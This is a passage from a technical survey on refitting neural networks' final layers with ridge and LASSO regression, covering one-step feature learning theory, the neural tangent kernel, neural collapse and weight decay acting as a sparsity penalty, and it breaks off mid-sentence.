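However, it can use them only to build a linear function. By combining neurons, a head of fixed norm can give the term (b·x)ᵏ a coefficient of order ηᵏ/N^((k−1)/2). For k = 1 this is η, which does not depend on N. For k = 2 it is η²/√N, so the quadratic term shrinks to zero as the network grows.

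Ba and colleagues prove a Gaussian equivalence theorem for this regime. For odd activations, a refit on the features h(wᵢ·x) has the same error as a refit on linear features with independent Gaussian noise added. A refit on linear features cannot learn the nonlinear part of the target, so the error has the same lower limit as with random features.

Within that limit, the step lowers the refit's error at any fixed penalty and for any ratios of n, d and N, provided that η, m and g₁ are all nonzero. With a large sample, the gain increases with η. It disappears as N/d goes to infinity. Simulations with d = 512 closely matched the predicted errors.

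In this comparison, the trained features use 2n labelled examples, n for the step and n for the head, while the random features use only n, so some of the gain may come from the extra labels. This objection does not apply to the large-step results, because the lower limit for fixed kernels holds for any fixed ratio of n to d.

### A large step

In the second scaling, η grows in proportion to √N. Each neuron's input shifts by an amount comparable to its initial value, and the head can use every power of b·x.

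To see what the head can build, consider only the neurons whose aᵢ shifts their input by about κ(b·x), for some number κ. The average of their outputs is close to a function of b·x alone, because their random parts wᵢ·x behave like independent noise and average out. If b points along u and z = u·x, this function is the average of h(κz + ξ) over a standard normal variable ξ. Since the aᵢ are random, some neurons will have the right shift for any κ. Ba and colleagues measure how well the best such function matches the target with

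τ = min over κ of E[(g(z) − E_ξ h(κz + ξ))²]

They then prove that, for a suitable range of penalties and a large enough ratio n/d, the refit's error is at most

10τ + C(√(τd/n) + d/n)

for some constant C. If τ is less than a tenth of the variance of the target's nonlinear part, then with enough data the refit does better than all the fixed kernels described above.

When h and g are both erf, averaging erf(κz + ξ) over ξ gives erf(κz/√3). Setting κ = √3 reproduces the target exactly, so τ = 0 and the error falls at least as fast as d/n, eventually dropping below 0.040. When both functions are tanh, the refit's error also falls below the limit for fixed kernels. When both are SoftPlus, a smooth version of ReLU, τ is about 0.03. In simulations of this case in the longer version of the paper, the error levelled off above zero even with a large step.

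The result for large steps thus depends on several conditions:

- The target varies along a single direction and is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded.
- Its linear part is not zero. If g(z) = |z| minus its mean, for example, then g₁ = 0 and b contains only noise.
- The activation function is bounded and suits the target well enough to make τ small.

The bound gives only an upper limit on the error, but Cui, Pesce and colleagues later derived equations for the error itself in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024). They show that after one large step, the network behaves like a random features model with a spike added to its weights. Its features are equivalent to ones that are nonlinear along the spike, whereas plain random features are equivalent to linear ones. A stronger spike makes it easier for the head to express nonlinear functions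 along that direction.

Moniri and colleagues studied the range between the two scalings by letting η grow as n^α. They found that the feature matrix gains a new spike each time α passes one of the values 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, and that the k-th spike corresponds to (b·x)ᵏ. These thresholds agree with the estimate above, since ηᵏ/N^((k−1)/2) stops shrinking when α reaches (k−1)/(2k). The refit still learns only linear functions when α is between 0 and 1/4, but it also learns the quadratic part of the target when α is between 1/4 and 1/3.

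### Deep linear networks: the same predictor, rescaled

A gradient step can also change the kernel a great deal without enabling the refit to learn anything new. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) study networks with several hidden layers and no activation function. These networks compute only linear functions of their input, but their training is still nonlinear. Bhandarkar and Hanin take one gradient step on all layers and let the width go to infinity. Then they fit ridge regression with the kernel of layer ℓ, using the same examples and labels as the gradient step. In the terms used earlier, this is a train-only refit.

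At initialisation, every layer has the kernel x·x′/d. Let K be its matrix on the training examples and k(x) the vector of similarities between x and those examples. After the step, the matrix becomes

K′ = K + s KyyᵀK

The added term has rank one and points along Ky, a smoothed version of the labels. Its strength in layer ℓ is s = η²(1² + 2² + … + ℓ²)/n², which is 385 times as large in the tenth layer as in the first. The similarities between a new input and the training examples change in the same way, from k(x) to k(x) + s(k(x)·y)Ky.

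We can now compare the two ridge predictors. The initial one is k(x)·α, where (K + λI)α = y. The refit has new coefficients α′, which satisfy (K′ + λI)α′ = y. Writing t for the number s yᵀKα′, we can rearrange this as

(K + λI)α′ = y − tKy

The refit's prediction at x is k(x)·(α′ + ty), by the formula for the new similarities. Multiplying the vector in brackets by K + λI gives

(K + λI)(α′ + ty) = y − tKy + tKy + λty = (1 + λt)y

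The two terms in Ky cancel. Hence α′ + ty = (1 + λt)α, and the refit's prediction is the initial prediction multiplied by c = 1 + λt, at every input. Solving for t gives

t = s yᵀKα / (1 + s yᵀK²α)

This is never negative, so c is at least 1. When λ = 0 and K is invertible, c equals 1 and the two predictors are identical for any step size.

In the two-point example from the first section, K is the identity, y = (2, 1), λ = 1, and the initial prediction at the new input is 1.5. With s = 1, t is 2.5/3.5 and c is about 1.71, so the refit predicts 2.57. As s grows, the prediction approaches 3, the value without a penalty, so the step undoes part of the shrinkage that the ridge penalty caused.

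The refit finds no new direction because every direction of the input was available before the step, and the kernel's extra term comes from the same inputs and labels as the ridge fit. The penalty shrinks the prediction less after the step because the label-aligned part of the features has become larger. With labels +1 and −1, multiplying all predictions by a positive constant changes none of their signs, so the refit would have the same classification accuracy before and after the step.

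The cancellation requires the refit to use the same labels that appear in the kernel's extra term. With fresh examples, that term would bring in information from the first dataset, and the refit would generally point in a different direction. Bhandarkar and Hanin attribute the contrast with Ba and colleagues to the absence of nonlinearity, but the two analyses also differ in their choice of refit data.

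Rescaling can still reduce the squared error. Ridge regression shrinks the fit most along low-variance directions, while rescaling by c enlarges it equally along all directions. With a small penalty and a large step, rescaling restores the fit along high-variance directions but leaves it shrunken along low-variance ones. This reduces the bias of the predictions but increases their variance from one training set to another.

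Bhandarkar and Hanin determine when a gradient step improves on ridge regression with the initial kernel for linear targets, in the limit where the number of examples n and the input dimension d grow together with n < d. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, no combination of step size and penalty beats ridge regression on the initial kernel with the best penalty. The same is true if the inputs have extra variance in one direction but the target doesn't depend on that direction. If the target does depend on it, one step can help. For example, when n = 0.2d and that direction has 11 times the variance of the others, they prove that a step helps if the squared alignment of the target with that direction, divided by the noise variance, is between about 0.13 and 0.48. A step may also help outside this range. In high dimensions the effect persists only if η²ℓ³ is comparable to d, which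 requires either a large step or a deep layer.

### A second step and other targets

A single step on a nonlinear network has two further limits. If the target depends on several directions, b is a single weighted mixture of them, and directions along which the target has no linear part contribute nothing to b. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) examines whether a second step removes these limits.

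They find that the second gradient is no longer close to rank one. It involves the vectors

bₖ = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ(b·xⱼ)ᵏxⱼ

which weight each input by its label and by a power of the first step's prediction. If the two step sizes grow as N^α₁ and N^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2, the number of these that add new directions to the weights is α₂/(1/2 − α₁), rounded down. It cannot exceed a limit set by the activation function. With exponents 0.3 and 0.4 there are two. If the exponents add up to less than 1/2 there are none, and two steps on the same data are equivalent to one step whose size is their sum.

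Whether the new vectors point towards the target depends on the data used for the second step. Take the target g(z) = z³ − 3z, which has no linear part, so b is pure noise. On a training example, b·xⱼ still includes a term of about (d/n)yⱼ from that example's own label. If the second step reuses the data, b₂ therefore weights inputs partly by yⱼ³. The cube of this target has a linear part, because the average of z(z³ − 3z)³ is 324, so b₂ has a component along u. If the second step uses fresh data, b·xⱼ is unrelated to yⱼ and the alignment is zero.

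Moniri and Hassani confirmed this in a simulation with 40,000 examples, 14,000 input dimensions and 20,000 neurons. The second singular vector of the weights aligned with u when they reused the data, but not when they used fresh data. Reusing the training labels lets the network learn a direction it would otherwise miss. Their theory describes the weights but does not give the error of a ridge refit after two steps.

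The gap between fixed and learned features also appears in the theory of in-context learning, a trained language model's ability to infer a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, compare two simple attention models. The first applies attention to fixed nonlinear features, and the second applies attention to the raw inputs and then a learned nonlinear function. With ample pretraining, the first needs a prompt of about dᵏ examples to recover the degree-k part of the target, while the second needs about d examples to recover all degrees at once. They too have to assume that the target has a linear part.

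### What one-step theory leaves out

In ordinary training, the head and the features change together over thousands of steps. After the first few steps, the gradient depends mainly on the residuals, so examples that the network already fits have little influence. One-step theory cannot describe this, because the first residuals are the labels. Moniri and Hassani's two-step analysis also leaves it out, because its loss rewards correlation between outputs and labels, so the gradient contains the labels rather than the residuals at both steps.

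The Gaussian equivalence for small steps extends to any fixed number of steps, but not to a number that grows with the size of the problem. Ba and colleagues saw it fail in a network with 512 input dimensions, ReLU activations and a ReLU target. At a step size of 0.1, refits first learned the linear part of the target. After about 30 steps they began to learn the nonlinear part as well, and the measured error fell below the theory's prediction. Many small steps can therefore allow a refit to learn nonlinear functions, as one large step can.

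Ba and colleagues fit the head to fresh examples, so their theorems are most relevant when features are pretrained on one dataset and the head is refitted on another. They give no guarantee when the head is refitted on the same examples used to train the features. Bhandarkar and Hanin analyse this case, but only for linear networks, and they leave open whether the effects of the first gradient step predict how well a network generalises later in training.

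## Ridge refits of ordinary networks during training

No simple formula gives the features of an ordinary network in advance, since it trains for thousands of steps, but an experimenter can still refit the head at any point. In 2017, Moreau and Audiffren proposed doing this routinely at the end of training and called the extra stage post-training.

### Post-training

Post-training follows a normal training run. It freezes every layer except the last and runs gradient descent on the head alone, usually for 100 steps. It adds an L2 penalty on the head whether or not the original training had one. It also switches off dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, because dropout would change the frozen features from step to step. To keep the total number of steps equal, the experiments compare a network trained for q ordinary steps with one trained for q − 100 ordinary steps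 and 100 steps of post-training.

Post-training lowered the test error of a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from 15.4% to 14.7%, after up to 90,000 steps of ordinary training. It also helped a recurrent network trained to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. That network's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing between, fell from 82.4 to 81.7. Both experiments used a penalty of 0.001.

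The gains were usually larger when training stopped early. For a small network on handwritten digits, post-training lowered the error from 10.7% to 9.2% after 1,000 steps, but only from 4.1% to 3.9% after 5,000. We would expect this if the final layer approaches its optimum as training converges.

However, better optimisation can't be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10, post-training improved the test results but slightly raised the training loss, which would have fallen if the head had only moved closer to the optimum of the original loss. Part of the gain may have come from the added penalty or from training the head without dropout, on the same complete features it receives at test time, but the experiment does not separate these causes.

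The advantage disappeared when the Penn Treebank network trained five times as long. Its perplexity was then 83.2 with or without post-training, which was worse than the 81.7 that the post-trained network had reached after the shorter training. Moreau and Audiffren conclude that the features had overfitted, so that even the best use of them no longer helped.

### Separating the head's error from that of the features

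In their regression experiments, they also computed the exact ridge head, which allows a more precise diagnosis. We can split the network's test error into the exact head's error and the difference between the two errors. The last column gives the error after 200 gradient steps of post-training.

| Data | Training iterations | Error with the exact head | Gap to the network's own head | Error after post-training |
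|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's | 250 | 0.119 | 0.713 | 0.434 |
| Parkinson's | 500 | 0.140 | 0.007 | 0.147 |
| Parkinson's | 750 | 0.131 | 0.003 | 0.132 |
| Simulated | 250 | 1.075 | 0.110 | 1.117 |
| Simulated | 500 | 0.447 | 0.086 | 0.450 |
| Simulated | 750 | 0.296 | 0.026 | 0.300 |

On the Parkinson's data, the network's error fell by 0.698 between 250 and 750 iterations, while the exact head's error rose by 0.012, so the gap between them shrank by 0.710. On these numbers, the network's head improved a great deal and its features became slightly worse. The exact head was unlikely to overfit much by itself, because it had only ten weights to fit to about 4,100 examples.

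The exact head's error peaked at 500 iterations, so the rise was not steady. On the simulated data, the error instead fell by almost three quarters, so most of the network's progress came from better features.

The size of the gap is also uncertain because the two penalties may not match. The network's loss averages over the n training examples, so the matching ridge formula should add nλ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, but the formula Moreau and Audiffren print adds only λ. If they used the printed formula to compute the exact head, its penalty was about 4,100 times weaker than the one in post-training, which may explain some of the gap.

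The last column shows that after 250 iterations on the Parkinson's data, 200 further gradient steps on the head reduced the error only to 0.434, compared with 0.119 for the exact head. Briefly training a head by gradient descent can therefore make the features look much less useful than they are, even when the head has only ten weights and the loss is convex.

### Keeping the head at its optimum

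Galashov, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Last Layer Optimization*, explain why gradient descent can be so slow here. They compare one gradient step on the head with an exact refit, under squared error and without a penalty. Let σᵢ² be the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ, and weight each one by the share of the squared residual that lies along its direction. Even with the best possible step size, the gradient step achieves at most the fraction

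(mean of σ²)² / (mean of σ⁴)

of the refit's reduction in loss. The fraction is 1 if all the eigenvalues are equal. If 1% of the squared residual lies along a direction with σ² = 100 and the rest along directions with σ² = 1, it is only 0.04. Learned features often have a few very large eigenvalues. Gradient descent quickly fits the labels along those directions, which leaves most of the residual along the others, where progress is slow.

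To fix this, they replace the head's gradient steps with the ridge formula throughout training. This takes little compute because of the envelope theorem, as in the work of Barboni and colleagues.

Large networks train on small batches of examples, which creates a new problem. A head fitted to one batch overfits it and changes abruptly with the next, so the features have no stable target. Galashov and colleagues therefore penalise the distance from the previous head instead of the size of the weights. For a network with one output, the new head is

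w = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹(Φᵀy + λw_old)

where Φ and y come from the current batch only.

In the two-point example, the feature vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the labels are 2 and 1, and λ = 1. If the head starts at zero, a batch with only the first point changes it to (1, 0). A batch with only the second point then changes it to (1, 0.5), keeping the weight learned from the first batch. An ordinary ridge fit to the second batch would give (0, 0.5).

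Each cycle of the algorithm takes one gradient step on the features and then updates the head using the next batch. Galashov and colleagues tested it on predicting 12 quantum-chemical properties of about 133,000 small molecules. With small batches, the version that used ordinary ridge fits never reached a reasonable error, and caught up only at a batch size of 2,048. The version with the distance penalty consistently beat ordinary training when both used plain stochastic gradient descent for the features. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the two performed about equally well.

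In a causal inference task, they also refitted the final heads on the whole training set as an independent check. For networks trained with their method, the refit barely changed the test error, so the remaining error did not come from incompletely trained heads.

The closed-form update slows training by about 10–15% for large batches, but with 4,096 features and batches of 32 it can make training take 2.4 times as long. It also requires a squared-error loss. In classification, the method matched cross-entropy training when the number of classes was small or moderate, but did worse when it was large.

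An optimal head can also stop feature learning. If every feature is orthogonal to the labels on the training set, the best head is zero, so the features receive no gradient. Galashov and colleagues prove that training almost surely avoids such points in the lazy, infinitely wide limit, but their proof does not cover networks whose features change substantially.

### Last-layer kernel or neural tangent kernel

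Refitting the head uses only the last layer's part of the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Regression with the full NTK takes far more computation because it requires gradients with respect to every weight. In *Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression*, Qadeer, Engel and colleagues (2024) examined how much accuracy is lost by using the last-layer kernel instead.

They trained 100 networks on each of three smooth functions of one variable, using about 200 evenly spaced points. The networks had three hidden layers of 128 tanh neurons. After 2,400 passes through the data, they fitted unpenalized regressions with both kernels to the same training points. Both regressions had much lower test errors than the networks themselves. The difference between the two kernels was small by comparison, and neither was always better.

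With ReLU activations, the advantage over the network almost vanished, and regression with the NTK tended to have the highest error. Qadeer and colleagues attribute this to the derivative of ReLU, which jumps from 0 to 1. The last layer's features have kinks but are continuous, whereas the NTK's features contain this derivative, so regression with the NTK can fit the training points with discontinuous functions that are inaccurate between those points.

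Regression on the features and regression with their kernel are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but in the experiment, regression on the features had test errors several orders of magnitude lower for the tanh networks. Forming the kernel matrix squares the singular values of Φ, so a ratio of one million between the largest and smallest becomes one trillion, which amplifies rounding errors. A ridge penalty reduces this problem, but rounding errors still matter for refits with λ close to zero.

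In a second experiment, tanh networks learned to separate two classes of points in a square. Logistic regressions with either kernel again beat the networks, even when the kernels came from barely trained networks. Part of the gap may reflect unfinished training, because training stopped once a network had classified 85% of its training points correctly, or after 4,000 passes.

Qadeer and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to distinguish two classes of images, saving the weights at regular intervals and repeating the experiment with 33 random seeds. After an initial phase of feature learning, regression with the NTK approached the network's final accuracy first. Regression with the last-layer kernel usually came next, and the network itself came last. So the features were useful before the network's own final layer could fully use them.

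They also tested three pretrained language models on 359 tweets labelled positive or negative. Training only a new head gave a test accuracy of 88.9% for Falcon 7B, 87.4% for Llama-2 7B and 85.9% for GPT-2. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 91.8%, 90.5% and 86.7%. In these models, most of the useful information was already available to a linear head.

The full NTK had a much larger advantage in Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments. Their networks had learned features from ImageNet, whereas the small networks of Qadeer and colleagues had trained on the same labels that the regressions used. A network's earlier layers probably need to change more for a new task, and only the NTK includes their gradients.

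In *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines*, Mercier and Santin (2026) apply a nonlinear kernel to the frozen features and fit a separate small regression around each test point, using its nearest training examples. They report that such heads use learned features more effectively than standard heads, particularly in transformers. But a nonlinear head can draw curved boundaries in feature space, so its success does not show that a better linear head exists.

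### When the two kernels agree

For a fully converged network with weight decay, the choice between the last-layer kernel and the NTK can make no difference. Lauditi and colleagues derive the NTK predictor from the training dynamics of infinitely wide networks, but a shorter argument gives the same formula.

Consider a ReLU network with κ layers of weights and no bias terms. Multiplying all its weights θ by a positive constant c multiplies its output by c^κ. Suppose that training minimises the squared error plus λ‖θ‖², and that the gradient has reached zero. Writing rⱼ for the residual on training example j, this means

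θ = (1/λ) Σⱼ rⱼ∇f(xⱼ)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions states that θ · ∇f(x) = κf(x). Taking the inner product of both sides of the equation with ∇f(x) therefore gives

f(x) = (1/(κλ)) Σⱼ rⱼ NTK(xⱼ, x)

This is kernel ridge regression with the final NTK and a penalty of κλ. The formula uses only the final gradients, so it applies even if the features changed greatly during training.

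The same steps work for the weights of a single layer. The network's output is proportional to the scale of each layer's weights, so ridge regression using any one layer's share of the NTK, with a penalty of λ, reproduces the network's predictions. For the last layer, this is the familiar result that a converged head equals its ridge refit. The last-layer kernel and the full NTK therefore give the same predictions if the penalty for the NTK is κ times as large.

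The network f(x) = awx, trained with λ = 0.5 on the single example x = 1 with label 2, confirms this. At the optimum, a² = w² = 1.5 and the network predicts 1.5. The last-layer kernel is then w² = 1.5, and ridge regression with this kernel predicts 2 × 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. The NTK is a² + w² = 3 and its penalty is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so ridge regression with the NTK also predicts 2 × 3/(3 + 1) = 1.5.

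The kernels can therefore disagree if training is unfinished or used no weight decay, if the output does not scale in this way, or if the regression uses different labels. The outputs of Qadeer and colleagues' tanh networks do not scale in this way, and the regression on Wei and colleagues' ImageNet networks used new labels.

Lauditi and colleagues also study training with random noise added to the weight updates, which keeps the weights fluctuating and prevents the gradient from settling at zero. With squared error, the final layer's weights follow a Gaussian distribution for any given features, and the mean of that distribution is a ridge solution. In the infinite-width limit, the last-layer kernel stops fluctuating, so the average prediction is that of ridge regression with this kernel and a penalty that grows with the noise.

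The kernels from feature learning generally predicted better than lazy ones. On CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars, they had lower test loss except in a narrow range of small training-set sizes, where the learned features could overfit and the lazy kernel sometimes did better. So a network can be an exact kernel predictor whether its features are good or bad.

### Alignment at every layer

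Linear regression on the frozen activations of any layer is kernel regression with that layer's kernel. Canatar and Pehlevan (2022), in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use this fact to motivate measurements of the layers' kernels, but they do not report the regressions' test errors.

Their main measure is centred kernel alignment, which compares a layer's kernel with an ideal kernel that equals 1 for two images of the same class and 0 for any other pair. Centring both kernel matrices removes components common to all images. The alignment is then the cosine similarity between the entries of the centred matrices, and a value of 1 means that they are proportional.

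The researchers trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with squared error for 5,000 passes, varying the optimiser, batch size, architecture and use of data augmentation. They kept the 36 networks whose training accuracy exceeded 95%. Test accuracy ranged from 58.2% to 94.7%. Alignment with the labels increased from the early layers to the late ones, on both training and test images. The table gives the correlation between alignment and test accuracy across the networks.

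| Images used to measure alignment | Last layer | Average over all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Test images | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The last-layer kernel on the training images was the worst predictor of test accuracy, partly because of the optimiser. Training with momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, was strongly correlated with last-layer alignment on the training images (0.94) but much less with test accuracy (0.45). In one network, the last two layers had an alignment of nearly 1 on the training images, but test accuracy was only 75.2%.

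### Neural collapse

A last-layer kernel can look almost ideal on the training images because of neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Late in training, when a classifier already fits its labels, the features of training examples in the same class converge towards their class mean. After subtracting their overall average, the class means become equally long and equally far apart, and the head's weight vectors line up with them. The kernel on the training set then depends only on which examples share a class.

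In the best of the 36 networks, the rank of the last-layer kernel fell from 256 to about 10, the number of classes. In the worst network, the rank stayed high throughout. But the network with 75.2% test accuracy had a collapsed last layer much like the best network's, so collapse on the training images does not guarantee good generalisation.

We can calculate what a train-only refit does after complete collapse. Suppose there are m training examples per class, and the class means μ_c are orthogonal with length r. The target for each class is 1 for its own examples and 0 for all others. Multiplying these targets by the kernel matrix K simply scales them by mr², so α equals the targets divided by mr² + λ. The refit's score for class c at a new input x is therefore

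m φ(x) · μ_c / (mr² + λ)

Changing λ multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so for any λ the refit predicts the class whose mean has the largest inner product with φ(x). The network's own head points along the same means, so it predicts the same class. This also holds when the means and targets are centred.

When a network has collapsed, the refit has the same test accuracy as the network, whether that is 58% or 95%. The refit's training error is also uninformative, because with 5,000 examples per class, r = 1 and λ = 1, the residual for the correct class is 0.0002 for every collapsed network.

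Despite this agreement, the features may still contain the information the task needs. On new inputs, they may also vary in directions orthogonal to the class means, and some of these directions may be useful. A held-out refit can use them, but a train-only refit gives them no weight because its head is a weighted sum of the training feature vectors, each of which equals a class mean.

In real networks, the features within each class collapse only approximately to their mean, so some variation remains. With a small enough λ, a refit can use this variation and differ from the network's own final layer, but the variation may be mostly noise. Refitting on features saved before the collapse, or on held-out examples, is a better test.

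### How normalisation can reverse a comparison

Many studies compare a trained network's features with those of a randomly initialised one to see what training contributed. The result can depend on whether the experimenter first centres or rescales the features. Leutenegger (2026) shows this with brain scans in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, which revises a result from his earlier work.

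The brain data were fMRI responses from the primary visual cortex (V1) of three people who viewed 720 photographs. The trained networks had learned to classify CIFAR-10 images. One of the methods, representational similarity analysis, involves no refit. For every pair of photographs, it measures how much the network's features differ and how much the brain responses differ. The network's score is the rank correlation between these two sets of differences.

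With the raw features, the untrained networks scored 0.030 higher than the trained ones, with a 95% interval from 0.018 to 0.042. After Leutenegger standardised each feature to mean zero and variance one across the photographs, the trained networks scored 0.011 higher, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.017. The networks, photographs and brain data were the same in both analyses.

The difference between two photographs was one minus the correlation between their response patterns. Each feature has its own average activation, and these averages form a profile that all photographs share. If the profile remains in the data, two photographs can appear similar mainly because both follow it strongly. The brain responses also have a shared profile. Leutenegger found that the untrained networks' advantage under this measure depended on leaving both profiles in the data. In a second dataset, with eight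 people, the advantage was absent with the standard normalisation of the brain data but appeared in all eight when he used the raw responses. Canatar and Pehlevan centre their kernels because of the same kind of distortion.

Leutenegger also used ridge regression to predict the response at each point in V1 from the features. The trained networks predicted the responses better than the untrained ones in both datasets, at every spatial resolution of the features that he tested. Adding a constant to the brain responses cannot affect this result, because each regression has an intercept and is scored by correlation across photographs. A simple set of brightness and contrast measurements predicted the responses better than any of the networks, so the trained networks' advantage does not show that they model V1 well.

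All these ridge regressions used standardised features, so the study does not show how a ridge comparison would come out with raw ones. In theory the choice can matter just as much. In the earlier example with 400 features and 100 training examples, the target depended only on one feature, which had a variance of 100, and the refit's test error was 0.001. If each feature is a single neuron, standardising them reduces that variance to 1 and raises the error to 0.75. Untrained features with equal variances give the same error, so training would appear to have achieved nothing.

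## LASSO refits and the choice of individual neurons

Rotating a network's features leaves the predictions of a ridge refit unchanged but can alter those of a LASSO refit. The two-point example, with feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and labels 2 and 1, shows by how much. Let LASSO minimise

½‖y − Φw‖² + λ(|w₁| + … + |w_M|)

with λ = 1. Each neuron is active on only one example, so we can find the two weights separately. The first minimises ½(2 − w₁)² + |w₁| and the second ½(1 − w₂)² + |w₂|. In both cases the solution is the label moved towards zero by 1, so w = (1, 0). The prediction at the new input (1, 1) is 1, compared with 1.5 for ridge regression.

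Rotating the features by 45 degrees changes the training vectors to (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2, and the new input to (√2, 0). All inner products stay the same, so ridge regression still predicts 1.5. But the entries of Φᵀy are now 3/√2 and −1/√2, or about 2.12 and −0.71. LASSO moves the first towards zero by 1 and sets the second to zero. Its prediction is √2 × (3/√2 − 1) = 3 − √2, or about 1.59. Two networks with the same kernel can therefore have different LASSO refits.

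The representer theorem fails for LASSO too. Take a single training example with feature vector (2, 1) and label 2. A ridge head is always a multiple of (2, 1), but LASSO with λ = 1 gives (0.75, 0), which is not. *When is there a representer theorem?* (2008) shows that the theorem requires a penalty that is a nondecreasing function of ‖w‖. *The representer theorem for Hilbert spaces* (2012) establishes this condition for all lower-semicontinuous penalties, which include the sum of absolute weights. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) points out that learning with a squared penalty is unaffected by any orthogonal change of features, whereas an L1 penalty guarantees this only for changes such as reordering them.

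The LASSO solution also depends on the scale of each neuron's activations. In the unrotated example, doubling the second neuron's activations brings it back into the solution, with a weight of 0.25. In a ReLU network, we can double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing the network's function, so a LASSO refit on raw features may select a neuron merely because its activations are large.

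### When a few neurons are enough

In the earlier case of 400 features with equal variance and 100 noiseless training examples, ridge regression with almost no penalty has a test error of 0.75, whatever the target's direction. If the target is a multiple of a single neuron and the features are Gaussian, LASSO with a small penalty almost always finds that neuron, and the error is close to zero. If the target's direction is random, no method can achieve an average error below 0.75, because the examples contain no information about the part of the target orthogonal to their feature vectors.

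*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) gives the general argument. If all directions of the input are equally likely and rotating the inputs leaves an algorithm's predictions unchanged, the algorithm has the same expected loss on a sparse target as on every rotated version of it, so it cannot benefit from sparsity. Ridge regression has this invariance. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves that logistic regression also has it when trained from zero weights by gradient flow, the limit of very small gradient steps. Leaving out the ridge penalty therefore does not make it possible to benefit from sparsity.

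*A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) reports that the number of examples needed for logistic regression with an L1 penalty grows logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. For rotation-invariant methods, it grows at least linearly in the worst case.

A LASSO refit tests whether a few of the network's own neurons are enough for the task, which is a narrower hypothesis than a ridge refit tests. There is some reason to expect this of trained networks, because ordinary weight decay can act as an L1 penalty on whole neurons.

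### How weight decay selects neurons

Consider a two-layer ReLU network in which each neuron contributes a·max(0, w·x) to the output, where w now stands for its incoming weights and a for its outgoing weight. Multiplying w by a positive number c and dividing a by c leaves the contribution unchanged. It also leaves the product |a|‖w‖ unchanged, but not the weight decay penalty, which we can write as

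(a² + ‖w‖²)/2 = |a|‖w‖ + (|a| − ‖w‖)²/2

For a fixed product |a|‖w‖, the penalty is smallest when |a| = ‖w‖, where it equals |a|‖w‖. If we rescale every neuron so that its incoming weights have length 1, its outgoing weight becomes s = a‖w‖, and the total penalty is the sum of the |s|, which is the LASSO penalty.

Parhi and Nowak's *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) traces an early version of this result to 1998, although it became well known only after its rediscovery in 2015. When a network has several outputs, the same argument gives the group LASSO, which tends to remove all of a neuron's outgoing weights together. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) proves that the equivalence still holds when the neurons have unpenalized biases. *Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime* (2026) uses the equivalence to impose a weighted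 L1 penalty on a ReLU network's neurons by adding squared penalties to both layers.

The L1 effect depends on training both layers. Freezing the features fixes w, so ‖w‖² is constant and the only penalty left is a²/2, which is a ridge penalty.

A diagonal linear network, in which each input coordinate has its own pair of weights, makes this easy to see. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, use the fact that training such a network with weight decay is equivalent to LASSO. For the two-point example, let

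f(x) = a₁w₁x₁ + a₂w₂x₂

and let the objective be half the squared error plus half the sum of all squared weights. If w₁ and w₂ stay fixed at 1, the best head is the ridge solution (1, 0.5). If all four weights train to the global minimum, the products a₁w₁ and a₂w₂ equal the LASSO weights, 1 and 0, so the second neuron disappears. A ridge refit on the trained features then gives the head (1, 0) and predicts 1, like the LASSO fit on the original inputs. The selection is now part of the kernel.

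A LASSO refit need not change a converged network either. With the same objective and a penalty strength λ, the gradient for a neuron's outgoing weight a is zero when the inner product of its features with the residuals equals λa. At convergence, |a| equals the length ‖w‖ of the neuron's incoming weights, so dividing the features by ‖w‖ turns this inner product into λ or −λ. This is the optimality condition for LASSO on the rescaled neurons, so the network's own head already solves that problem with the same λ. If a LASSO refit on the rescaled neurons removes many more of them, it must have used a larger λ, or training had not converged.

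Convergence can be slow. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, show that under gradient flow the difference a² − ‖w‖² shrinks as e^(−2λt), so the two terms balance slowly when λ is small. They trained a network of 200 ReLU neurons on four points, starting close to the lazy regime. By epoch 447 the network fitted the data, but its neurons still pointed in widely scattered directions. The neurons' contributions shrank until about epoch 16,000. By epoch 80,000, the neurons had gathered into two tight groups, and the learned function closely matched the target, a sum of two ReLU functions.

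A LASSO refit at epoch 447 could select a few of the 200 neurons, but it couldn't turn them towards the target's two directions, because freezing the features stops the neurons from moving. Freezing also stops the layers from exchanging scale.

The second loss matters only if the frozen set lacks the right neurons. *A Library of Mirrors* (Zeger, Wang and colleagues) proves that, for one-dimensional inputs, training a two-layer network with weight decay is equivalent to LASSO on an explicit, fixed list of ramp functions that bend at the training points. Given that list, a LASSO fit would find an optimal network without any feature learning. But the last hidden layer of a trained network contains only the neurons that training happened to produce.

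### Sparse final layers for large networks

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, fitted sparse heads to large image and text networks. They wanted a final layer that a person could inspect, which is hard when each class score depends on 2,048 features. They used the elastic net, which combines the two penalties:

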